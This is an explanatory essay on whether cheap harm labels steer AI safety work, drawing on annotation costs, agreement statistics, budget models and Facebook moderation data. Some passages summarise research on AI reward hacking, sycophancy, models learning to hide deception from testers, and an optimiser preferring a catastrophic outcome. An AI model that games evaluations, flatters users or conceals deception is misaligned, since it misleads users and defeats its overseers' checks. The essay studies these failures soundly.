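# Do cheap labels decide which AI harms get trained against?

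## What a harm label is and what it costs

Developers of chatbots, image generators and content filters reduce harmful output largely by training on examples. People judge which items in a sample are harmful, and engineers train a model on those judgements. A *harm label* is one of these judgements, recording whether a piece of content or a conversation is harmful and in what way. Almost anyone can label an explicit photograph in seconds. Other labels, such as whether somebody has come to depend on a chatbot, require an expert, a long record of conversations or months of waiting.

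The difference in price may shape which harms developers work on. *Mitigation effort* means the money, staff, training data, filters and tests that go into reducing a harm, not the reduction achieved. If mitigation effort goes where labels are cheap, a large harm with expensive labels could get very little. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends a lot on how people produce labels.

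### From a written rule to a trained model

A hate speech label starts with a policy category. In 2022, Twitter's rules prohibited directly attacking groups defined by traits such as race, religion or gender, or promoting violence against them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) turned that policy into instructions for annotators, who had to label each tweet as hate, offensive or neutral. Abuse that did not target a protected group counted as offensive, which the policy allowed. The data do not record harms that fit none of these labels.

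The next step is to label examples. Three native speakers labelled every tweet separately, and the majority decided. To catch careless work, the team hid four known positives in each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed them. The lead author then rechecked every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. All this work has to be repeated when the rule changes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who flagged material that merely looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the written definition. Better training would probably help, but policies change often, and retraining every group of annotators each time costs too much.

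Developers then use the labels to train a *classifier*, a model that scores new material. The TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out to build one for toxic text in 2021. The classifier would learn from labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, then check ChatGPT's replies before users saw them. It could also remove toxic passages from the training data of later models. Chatbot developers also use *reward models*, which learn from people's ratings of past responses and then score new ones. In *preference training*, the developer adjusts the chatbot towards responses that people, or other models, rated higher.

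In each case the score is the training signal. A harm without labels affects that signal only through what carries over from similar harms, and wrong labels go in along with the right ones. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people re-annotated prompts from WildGuardMix, a training set for safety classifiers, 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and harmful. The sample deliberately leaned towards borderline prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, so the rate for the whole set should be lower. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that a new team of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

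The last kind of label is a benchmark score. A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare how safely models behave. In *red teaming*, testers try to make a model behave badly in order to find and fix failures. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), from Microsoft, is a benchmark for harms to disabled people, with 175 prompts in twelve categories. Two annotators judged each of the 525 responses that three models gave to these prompts. Among the responses on which both annotators agreed, 17.5% were harmful. After a fifth person settled the 143 disputed responses, the rate over the full set was 23.6%. The models' responses were the same, so the six-point difference comes from how disagreements between annotators were handled.

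### What goes into the cost

*Label cost* means the money, expertise, context and waiting time needed to get a reliable label, plus the strain on the annotator. Disagreement between annotators raises it, because resolving the disagreement takes more annotators per item, more training, or someone senior to break ties.

The best-documented prices come from OpenAI's contracts with Sama, an outsourcing firm that employed data labellers in Kenya. Perrigo reported three contracts from late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling text descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama disputed the take-home figures, giving a range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

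Neither company published a price per passage, but one can estimate it from the labellers' quotas. Three employees said their quota was 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, which would mean OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents a passage. Sama said the quota was 70, which would mean about $1.61. At the employees' figures, a junior labeller took home about 5 to 9 cents a passage. Passages ranged from 100 words to well over 1,000.

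Those cents don't measure the harm to the workers. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality taking place in front of a child, and said, "That was torture." The four called the counselling sessions rare and unhelpful, while Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually and in groups. Such strain harms the workers first, but it also interrupts the supply of labels. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo attributes the decision to the traumatic nature of the work, while managers told employees that a TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook had prompted it.

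These labels were also sometimes hard to assign. One Sama worker had to classify a piece of erotica that opens with a rape and later describes the victim as reciprocating. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

Cheap labels can also be unreliable. Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, paid crowdworkers $2 to classify 25 videos, or 8 cents a video, and had three people judge each one. The majority verdict on whether a video was harmful matched the trained annotators' verdict only 66% of the time. For 39% of the videos that the crowd considered harmful, no two of the three workers picked the same kind of harm. The trained annotators were ten communication students who met regularly to resolve hard cases and took four months to label 19,422 videos.

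Some categories need annotators who are harder to find than students. Kim and colleagues ran five workshops with more than 100 disabled participants to develop a list of harms to label, then relied on four annotators with lived experience of disability. Outsiders can easily see the danger in telling a blind person to touch a hot pan while frying an egg, but it is harder for them to notice pity, or a job list that subtly steers a deaf person towards less ambitious work. Certain mental-health labels need clinicians.

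### Agreement, and why 97% can mean little

*Annotator agreement* is how often independent labellers give the same answer. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often report *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 tweets and each flags 15 as scams, but only 4 tweets appear on both lists. They agree on 978 tweets, so raw agreement is 97.8%. Two people who each flagged 15 tweets at random would agree on about 97.0%, nearly all of them tweets that neither flagged, so kappa is 0.26. If the lists had shared 11 tweets instead of 4, raw agreement would have risen only to 99.2%, while kappa would have risen to 0.73.

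The Tonneau audit shows almost exactly this pattern. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both scams and adult content, but kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content across the eight languages studied. For the choice between hate, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50 for all samples combined and averaged 0.47 across languages, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The ranking is tentative because the hate figure covers a three-way choice and the others a yes-or-no question, and because the gap between adult content (0.53) and scams (0.33) was much smaller in the samples from four English-speaking countries.

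Raw agreement can also be high while kappa is low when most items are harmful. Jo and colleagues' trained annotators agreed 88% of the time on harmful versus harmless, with a kappa of 0.37, in a sample that was 81% harmful. Jo and colleagues argue that kappa is too severe on such data, and a statistic less sensitive to imbalance gave 0.72. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on the safety of AI counselling, reports 86.8% agreement between a model's verdicts and a human annotator's, with a kappa of 0.33. No single statistic is correct here, but for a rare harm it is more useful to know whether annotators pick out the same few items, which raw agreement barely measures.

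Agreement also responds to money. Jo and colleagues measured it for each category, retrained their annotators, and measured again:

| Category of harm | First round | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 87% | 96% |
| Sexual | 78% | 95% |
| Clickbait | 77% | 81% |
| Physical | 72% | 90% |
| Information | 71% | 91% |
| Hate and harassment | 59% | 85% |

These are raw percentages, so part of the spread could reflect how common each category was. Still, further training raised agreement on hate by 26 points, which suggests that much of the initial disagreement was about how to apply the codebook.

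The category at the top, "addictive", covers videos that show gameplay, gambling, or the promotion of drugs, smoking or alcohol. Jo and colleagues deliberately excluded any category that an annotator could not observe in the content, and they criticise earlier lists of harms for mixing in categories defined by their effects. That is a defensible choice for a labelling scheme, but it means that an annotator who marks a casino video as addictive has recorded a visible feature, and nobody has checked whether a viewer gambled more afterwards. The label is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm of interest. The 87% is therefore evidence that people can recognise content such as gambling, but not that addiction is cheap to label.

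More training does not always resolve disagreement between annotators. In DisaBench, kappa was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (responses that ignore a disability where it is relevant), while physical harm and stereotyping had the highest agreement. Annotators gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. Training them all to give the same answer would produce agreement, but it would reflect the instructor's view of a question on which disabled people differ. Low agreement also does not necessarily mean that a harm is trivial. Annotators rated the erasure prompts among the most harmful, at an average of 4.55 out of 5, although that average rests on only ten prompts.

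### A slur, a hateful comment and a dependent user

Matching text against a list of slurs costs almost nothing, because software does the work once someone has written the list. But a match only shows that a word is present, not that the text is hate speech. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) uses a corpus of 40,000 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Human annotators labelled 51% of them derogatory. In the rest, people had reclaimed the word for their own group, mentioned it without malice, or used an unrelated word with the same spelling. A filter that treated every match as hate would mislabel about half of these comments, though the share would differ elsewhere because the corpus deliberately draws on both hostile and supportive communities.

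Classifying how a slur is used takes more than the text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) distinguishes pride, counter-speech, quotation, discussion and several other uses. Which one applies often depends on who is speaking, as *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out. A word list doesn't contain that information, and annotators may not have it either. One of the prompts in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of AI moderation of reclaimed slurs, works around this by telling the model to assume that the post's author belongs to the group that reclaimed the word, so the label depends on a guess about the author.

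The opposite error is to miss hate speech that contains no slur. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives the example of a reader's comment in mangled Spanish, roughly "no work, no beer". On its own it reads as a poor joke, but the reader posted it under a news story about work requirements for food stamps, where it implies that Latino immigrants abuse the programme. To label it, an annotator has to read the story and know the stereotype. The project's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.98 on 648 comments, after practising and discussing the task at length. Judgements of hate in context can therefore be very reliable, at least between two well-practised annotators, but the reading and discussion take time. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) tested a similar point with 6,846 pairs of comments. Annotators labelled each reply once with the preceding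 comment and once without it, and the labels of some replies changed between hate, opposition to hate, and neutral.

Dependence on a chatbot is another kind of problem, because there may be no harmful message for an annotator to mark. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of a person who relied on one AI companion for over a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. When an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt something like grief. Dependence can be both a diffuse and a delayed harm. A *diffuse harm* is spread so thinly over many people or conversations that no single output shows it. A *delayed harm* appears only some time after the output that contributed to it.

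Some related labels are cheap. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used an *AI judge*, a language model that assigns labels in place of a human annotator. It made about 36 million classifications over 3 million conversations, checking for cues such as the assistant using a pet name or the user seeming "potentially dependent". These labels describe what the text looks like. To find out how people were doing, the same researchers ran a 28-day trial with 981 participants, paid each of them $100, and gave them questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The payments came to nearly $100,000 for 981 sets of answers, which would have paid for labelling well over 100,000 passages at the Sama workers' quotas. The participants sent and received more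 than 300,000 messages, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), so there was one final score for about every 300 messages. Even with a perfect questionnaire, a developer could not have worked out from that score which of the 300 messages to train against.

Careful reading of transcripts can reveal only some of the harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three to five people code each of 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The coders found signs of heavy reliance in 63.2% of conversations and signs of harm, which they coded separately, in 10.5%. Agreement was good, with a median of 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. But the most common codes were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion,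 neither of which is a harm in itself. Compulsively returning to the chatbot, which is much closer to what people mean by dependence, appeared only once in 12,726 user turns, perhaps because most of that behavior happens outside the transcript.

Waiting to see whether harm develops can mean losing participants. A five-week experiment in 2024 had people use chatbots daily for social and emotional purposes. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports that 14.8% of participants had at least one symptom of dependence at the end, but there was no measurable average rise. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a year later with a $20 survey, which 114 of 149 people answered. The 35 who did not were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who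 answered. If such people are more prone to dependence, the delay removed some of the cases the study most needed. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use.

Shorter studies may miss effects that build up slowly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants stopped using ChatGPT, and loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer. Hours of daily use made no detectable difference. Loneliness isn't dependence, and account age could reflect many other differences between people, but the result is consistent with a slow effect. Even after a longer study, people may still dispute the label. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found a mismatch between current dependence scales and participants' own reports of being dependent.

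### Three versions of the claim

The claim that cheap labels decide which harms get trained against can mean at least three things, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that label cost and effort are correlated, with cheaply labeled harms getting more effort. Testing it would mean listing harms before looking at anyone's spending, then measuring label cost and effort separately for each. Social media platforms publish a *proactive rate*, the share of the content they acted on that they found before any user reported it. They also publish *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that were views of rule-breaking content. (Elsewhere the word just means how common a harm is.) Neither measures effort. The proactive rate will tend to be high wherever detection is easy, so comparing it with label cost is close to comparing a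 thing with itself. Budgets, headcount, and counts of training examples and tests would be better measures. Agreement between labelers is also a poor stand-in for label cost when used alone. Scams had the lowest kappa in the Twitter audit, yet Twitter removed them far more often than hate.

A stronger version of the claim is causal: developers put effort into these harms *because* the labels are cheap. A correlation can't establish this, since effort may also make labels cheaper. Jo and colleagues spent time on hate speech, and its labels became more reliable. A company that has worked on a harm for ten years will have guidelines, trained staff and old datasets, which make its next label cheap. Laws or public anger could also both drive effort and produce clear definitions. Testing the causal claim requires a change in label cost that leaves the harm, the law and the publicity alone, or an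 experiment that varies the cost on purpose. Sama's withdrawal was nearly such a case. If OpenAI had then done less about sexual abuse, hate and violence, that would have been some evidence for the causal claim, while if it had simply bought the labels elsewhere at a higher price, that would have been evidence against it. Perrigo could not establish whether OpenAI used other labelling firms.

Even if cheap labels do decide which harms get trained against, the strongest claim, that this misallocates money, doesn't follow. A cheap label can be a good reason to act, because the same money then prevents more harm. To show misallocation, one would have to show that moving the next dollar from a harm with cheap labels to one with expensive labels would reduce total harm. That requires estimates of how large each harm is, in comparable units, and of how much the extra dollar would achieve. But estimating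 the size of a harm also requires labels, so the harms with the most expensive labels will usually have the worst estimates. This makes misallocation hardest to demonstrate in the cases where people most suspect it.

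## The economic argument that effort follows cheap labels

A developer who cares equally about every kind of harm can still protect people very unevenly, because a dollar buys much more protection against some harms than others. This is partly because some labels cost more than others, and partly because annotators get some judgements wrong more often, so the developer needs more labels to learn the same thing.

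### What mistakes add to the price

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question and give the wrong answer at random a share e of the time. The number of labels a developer needs to train a classifier to a given accuracy then grows roughly as

1 / (1 − 2e)²

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a result of this form in the late 1980s. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains where the factor comes from. To choose between two classifiers, a developer counts how often each one disagrees with the labels. If one classifier is perfect and the other is wrong about 10% of items, the gap is 10 percentage points when the labels are clean. If annotators get a quarter of the labels wrong, the perfect classifier disagrees with 25% of the labels and the other with 30%, so the gap is only 5 points. The better classifier still has fewer disagreements on average,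 but chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels.

The multiplier, which is the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label, is 1.23 at 5% errors, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, no number of labels is enough, because they are no better than chance. Matching one clean label therefore costs about $0.12 with $0.10 labels that have 5% errors, and $80 with $20 labels that have 25% errors. The errors widen the cost ratio from 200:1 to about 650:1. Both label prices are close to real ones. Jo and colleagues paid 8 cents for a crowd label, and Suh and colleagues paid $20 for a survey.

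Labels with a low fee can also turn out to be expensive. A majority verdict from three of Jo and colleagues' crowdworkers cost 24 cents and matched the trained annotators' verdict only 66% of the time. If the trained annotators were right and the crowd's errors were random, the multiplier would be almost 10, which would bring the real price to about $2.30.

Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of the multiplier. If half the items are harmful and two annotators err independently at the same rate, e, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so the multiplier is 1/kappa. A kappa of 0.5 doubles the number of labels needed, and the 0.09 that Kim and colleagues found for pity would multiply it by 11. This formula doesn't hold for rare harms. It also assumes every disagreement is an annotator's mistake, which is doubtful for pity.

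Annotators' errors are not purely random, because some items are harder to label than others. Diochnos describes a more realistic model in which the error rate varies by item but always stays below a half, so the correct answer still wins on average. That condition fails when most annotators miss a coded insult, and buying more labels from the same people repeats the mistake. The formula assumes random error, so it understates the cost of labeling these harms, which includes finding different annotators.

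### Two harms and one budget

A small example shows what these prices do to a budget. Let the harm that a developer averts be

S × (1 − exp(−b/k))

where S is the size of the harm, b is the spending on it, and k is the label-cost scale. Spending an amount k averts about 63% of the harm, and each further dollar averts less than the one before. Give the cheap harm S = 1 and k = 10, and the costly harm S = 3 and k = 600. The costly harm is three times as large, but the same fraction of it costs sixty times as much to avert.

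The best plan puts each dollar wherever it averts the most harm. The first dollar averts S/k, which is 0.1 for the cheap harm and 0.005 for the costly one. Returns on the cheap harm then fall, and they reach 0.005 after 10 × ln 20, or about 30. Below that budget the costly harm gets nothing. Above it, the developer splits the money so that the last dollar on each harm averts the same amount:

| Budget | Spent on cheap harm | Spent on costly harm | Cheap harm averted | Costly harm averted |
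|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 31 | 69 | 96% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 954 | 99% | 80% |

In this example, people exposed to the larger harm get far less protection even though nobody is biased or careless. The developer knows how large both harms are and minimises their total.

The harm that receives more spending can also be the one that receives less protection. At a budget of 100, someone reading the accounts would conclude that the developer favours the harm with costly labels, while someone looking at the results would conclude that the developer neglects it. This is a problem for the claim that effort follows cheap labels, because mitigation effort means spending, and above a budget of about 61 the harm with costly labels receives more of it. At a budget of 100, spending per unit of harm is still higher for the harm with cheap labels (31 against 23), but that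 difference disappears at a budget of about 126. The example therefore supports the claim about effort only when the budget is small, but gives much stronger support to the idea that protection follows cheap labels.

### When rewarding results crowds out everything else

Unlike the developer in the example, who is a single mind with a single goal, a real company has managers who must judge staff by some measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers to a statewide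 test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. They assume that how tiring the work is depends only on the contractor's total hours, and that people like to work up to a point. For a fixed wage, then, the contractor will put in some hours and won't mind how the homeowner divides them between tasks.

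If the homeowner then adds a bonus for finishing on time, an extra hour spent on punctuality earns the contractor money and an extra hour spent on detail doesn't, though both take the same effort. The contractor therefore puts all their effort into punctuality. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, because the contractor had no preference before. If the job is worthless when done without any care, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even when the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

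This extreme result needs several things to be true. The worker must have no measured reward for the neglected task and no personal reason to prefer it, and the two kinds of effort must be perfect substitutes. Economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. In the more general version of the model, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

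B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises. The subtracted term is the value lost when effort moves away from the unmeasured task. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the employer should reward the measured task more.

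Safety work probably includes both complements and substitutes. Guidelines for labelling hate speech make it easier to label harassment, so those tasks are partly complements. An engineer who spends a week on a slur classifier can't spend that week designing a study of dependence, so those tasks are closer to substitutes. If managers judge the engineer by the fall in flagged outputs, the study of dependence gets less time.

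Companies can avoid this trap, and much of the 1991 paper is about how sensible employers do so. They can weaken the incentive or split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers divide many tasks unequally, one should get all the tasks that are easy to monitor, with strong incentives, and the other should get all the tasks that are hard to monitor. An AI company could copy this by making a separate team responsible for long-term effects on users and not paying that team based on monthly metrics. Some evidence suggests that firms respond to measurement problems in this way. In studies of electronics companies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force instead of using outside representatives on commission.

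A company has less control over incentives when it is the agent. If customers, journalists and regulators compare companies by published safety scores, the company's managers cannot weaken the incentive to raise those scores.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory one level down, with the developer as principal and the AI model as agent. The model divides limited effort among many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the model's behavior. A quality with true value w gets a weight of (1 − λ)w if the evaluation doesn't cover it, and (1 − λ)w + λr if the evaluation rewards it at rate r. Wang and Huang prove that the model never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the uncovered qualities, and usually puts in less.

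For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation rewards only one of them, at its true value, and λ is 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, an even split is ideal, but the model puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality. Total quality is only about 5% lower than with an even split, so a lopsided split doesn't always do much harm. If the first bit of effort on a quality yields only a modest return, the missed quality can get no effort.

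The result follows almost directly from the weights, which already undervalue the qualities that evaluation misses. It is more useful to ask how large λ is in a real model, which Wang and Huang propose estimating by comparing behavior with and without evaluation. Their proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so it leaves out any carry-over from training on a similar harm. Their account of sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of truth) still illustrates a labelling problem well. Raters who struggle to tell an uncomfortable correct answer from a pleasing wrong one will overweight user satisfaction, and the model will learn to please users.

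### When the label becomes the target

An obvious response to an expensive label is to buy a cheaper one that usually goes along with it. *Goodhart's law* is the standard warning about this. It holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe over-optimisation as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. They distinguish four ways in which this happens, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses to analyse safety evaluations of language models. All four have counterparts in harm labels:

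- Regressional: a developer who picks the model with the best score partly picks the luckiest one.
- Extremal: the score tracked harm in ordinary responses, but training produces unusual responses where it no longer does.
- Causal: pet names accompany dependence on a chatbot, but removing the pet names leaves the dependence in place.
- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal exploits the measure, such as a user who misspells a slur to get past a filter.

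How much damage this does depends on the errors in the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the result that optimising a proxy harder keeps improving the real outcome if very large errors are rare compared with very large real improvements. As large errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes the real outcome worse.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the worst case. An AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. People value the combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The system's values match theirs on the first three but put the crash at 1, so a powerful optimiser with those values will choose the crash every time. The theorem behind the example shows that values like these can pass the developers' test,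 but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

An unlabelled harm is like a value that the proxy leaves out. According to Cross and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) found conditions under which every proxy that omits one thing people value leads to catastrophe. In a 2026 review, Neth objected that this covers only one kind of proxy, since a proxy can also respond to everything people value, but in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues then found a condition under which these simplified proxies can be catastrophic too. So having a cheap label for every harm doesn't guarantee safety.

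Goodhart's law also makes it harder to tell which harms get the effort. A company could budget heavily for "dependence" but spend all the money on pet names and other cues that an AI judge can spot. Its budget would then show a large commitment to a harm that is expensive to label, although the work targeted only a cheaply labeled proxy.

### Slow feedback and problems that leaders can't see

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) extends the worry from single companies to society. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for the second goal, because no one can quickly test whether Alice helped create the society Bob wants. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure over short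 periods. Christiano thinks machine learning widens the gap between these goals and harder-to-measure ones, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for reaching the measurable goals. People can patch the proxies for a while, but he expects the patching to become too complex for unaided human judgement.

This forecast is about the whole economy, and a finding that chatbot companies neglect dependence would not establish it. The importance of time does carry over. The budget example includes waiting in k, as though a company could pay to avoid it, but money can't make a six-month outcome arrive in a week. A company that releases a new model every few months may not learn the outcome until it has already replaced the model it was studying.

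Some labels may be impossible to get, even for a patient developer. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls testing for toxic language "relatively straightforward" and contrasts it with testing for deception. If a model seems to deceive its testers less often after training, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception, and the labels would be the same in either case.

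Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving *legible* problems, the ones company leaders and policymakers can understand, can backfire. These decision-makers are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may release one with *illegible* problems, which are obscure to them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

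The two-harm example can show the mechanism. With a budget of 30, the developer averts nearly all of the cheap harm, and total harm falls from 4 to about 3.05. Suppose this success persuades the company to release the product to twice as many people. Total harm is then about 6.1, more than if the developer had done nothing and kept the smaller audience. (The benefits of the product would double as well, so this alone doesn't make the release a mistake.)

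Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless, fixing a legible problem is simply good, because it does not speed up the release. Dai also restates Christiano's counterargument that solving the legible problem may be a prerequisite for solving the less legible one. For example, aligning current models could build the skills for aligning much stronger ones.

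Legibility is separate from label cost, since a news story can make a user's dependence on a chatbot obvious to any executive without making it cheaper to label. Dai remarks that problems illegible to leaders are likely to be illegible to researchers and funders too, and so neglected. A follow-up post, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, gives the philosophical competence of AI systems as an example. The lack of a workable label could plausibly keep a harm illegible for longer, because funders would have no figure to look at.

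### How much depends on the assumptions

The budget example assumes a fixed budget, known severities and label costs that never fall. Relaxing each assumption changes the result by a different amount.

The budget is the easiest assumption to relax. If it rises from 100 to 1,000, the harm with expensive labels gets 95% of the money, and the developer averts 80% of that harm. Label costs of this size therefore can't explain why a rich company would leave a large harm almost untouched. The company may have other reasons, such as customers not paying for the protection. Legal pressure or an obviously severe harm can also bring in money that would never have gone to the harm with cheap labels.

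Misjudging severity has a modest effect on spending at moderate budgets. If the developer put the costly harm's size at 1 when it was actually 3, it would spend 58 out of 100 on that harm instead of 69. The error matters more at small budgets, because the costly harm would get nothing until the budget reached about 41, instead of 30. A developer who has never measured a harm may put its size at zero, and then the harm gets nothing at any budget.

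The assumption about costs is the weakest of the three. Retraining annotators made hate labels more reliable in Jo and colleagues' study, and better methods can also help. Majority voting does not avoid the noise factor, according to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), because the number of workers per item grows by the same 1/(1 − 2e)². The paper aims for a training method that avoids multiplying the total cost by that factor.

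Suppose a research project costing 40 would make the costly labels ten times cheaper, cutting k from 600 to 60. With a total budget of 100, the developer would have 60 left and would avert 77% of the harm with cheap labels and 53% of the harm with costly ones. Total harm averted would rise from 1.28 to 2.36, and the project would be worth buying at any price up to about 75. But a developer who always funds whatever averts the most harm per dollar today would never start it, because the project averts nothing until it is finished. If cheap labels do cause a serious misallocation, I think it is most likely to be a failure to fund research on measurement.

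It is still reasonable to start with cheap harms. Spending a budget of 30 on the cheap harm averts 0.95, while spending it on the costly harm, which is the largest, averts only 0.15. Early work on cheap harms can also produce the tools and trained staff that the harder ones need. But it would be a mistake to continue once the returns have mostly run out. Raising spending on the cheap harm from 30 to 100 averts only another 0.05, whereas the best plan averts another 0.33 with the same money.

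### What the evidence could show

The budget argument and the incentive argument often predict the same neglect, but they come apart in several places:

- If tight budgets are the cause, costly harms should get a growing share of spending as safety budgets grow. If incentives are the cause, more money won't help much while managers and outsiders keep rewarding the same measured results.
- Introducing a new score for one harm should draw effort away from unscored harms under the incentive argument, even with the total budget unchanged. Where the tasks are complements, the unscored harms should benefit instead.
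- When labels for a harm become cheaper and nothing else changes, protection against it should improve. Spending is a less reliable sign. In the example with a budget of 100, spending on the costly harm rises from 69 to 80 if k falls to 60 at no charge, then drops to about 55 if k falls all the way to 10.
- Training hard against a cheap proxy should improve the proxy more than the harm behind it, and with enough training the harm may get worse.
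- Large, early spending on a harm whose labels were still expensive would count against label cost as the deciding factor, especially at a company with little money for safety.

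## Evidence from social media moderation, 2018 to 2026

Social media companies removed harmful posts at scale for years before AI companies trained chatbots not to produce harmful content, and Facebook has published results by category of harm since 2018. These records make it possible to compare harms with cheap labels to harms with expensive ones within one company. They rarely include spending, so they are better evidence of how well users were protected than of how much effort the company put into reducing each harm.

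### Nudity and hate speech on Facebook

Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018. *Facebook: We're better at policing nudity than hate speech* (MPR News, 2018) reports that automated tools found between 86% and 99.5% of the nudity, graphic violence and terrorist propaganda that Facebook identified. For hate speech, the company found only 38% itself, and users reported the rest.

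A few weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had explained to analysts that it was "much easier to make an AI system that can detect a nipple" than to work out what counts as hate speech. VentureBeat (2018) reports that he accepted the criticism as fair and expected the company to improve.

The budget argument predicts a gap like this, but label cost is only part of the explanation. In 2018 software was much better at recognising images than at processing language, so even free and perfectly reliable labels would probably have produced a worse classifier for hate speech than for nudity. Terrorist propaganda is also hard to explain by label cost alone. Deciding which groups are terrorists takes specialists, yet Zuckerberg told Congress that AI took down 99% of content related to the Islamic State before any human saw it. Facebook probably had to pay for that judgement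 once per group instead of once per post, because software could then search for the group's flag.

The proactive rate for hate speech soon caught up:

| Period | Share of removed hate speech that Facebook found itself |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 23.6% |
| Early 2018 | 38% |
| First quarter of 2020 | 88.8% |
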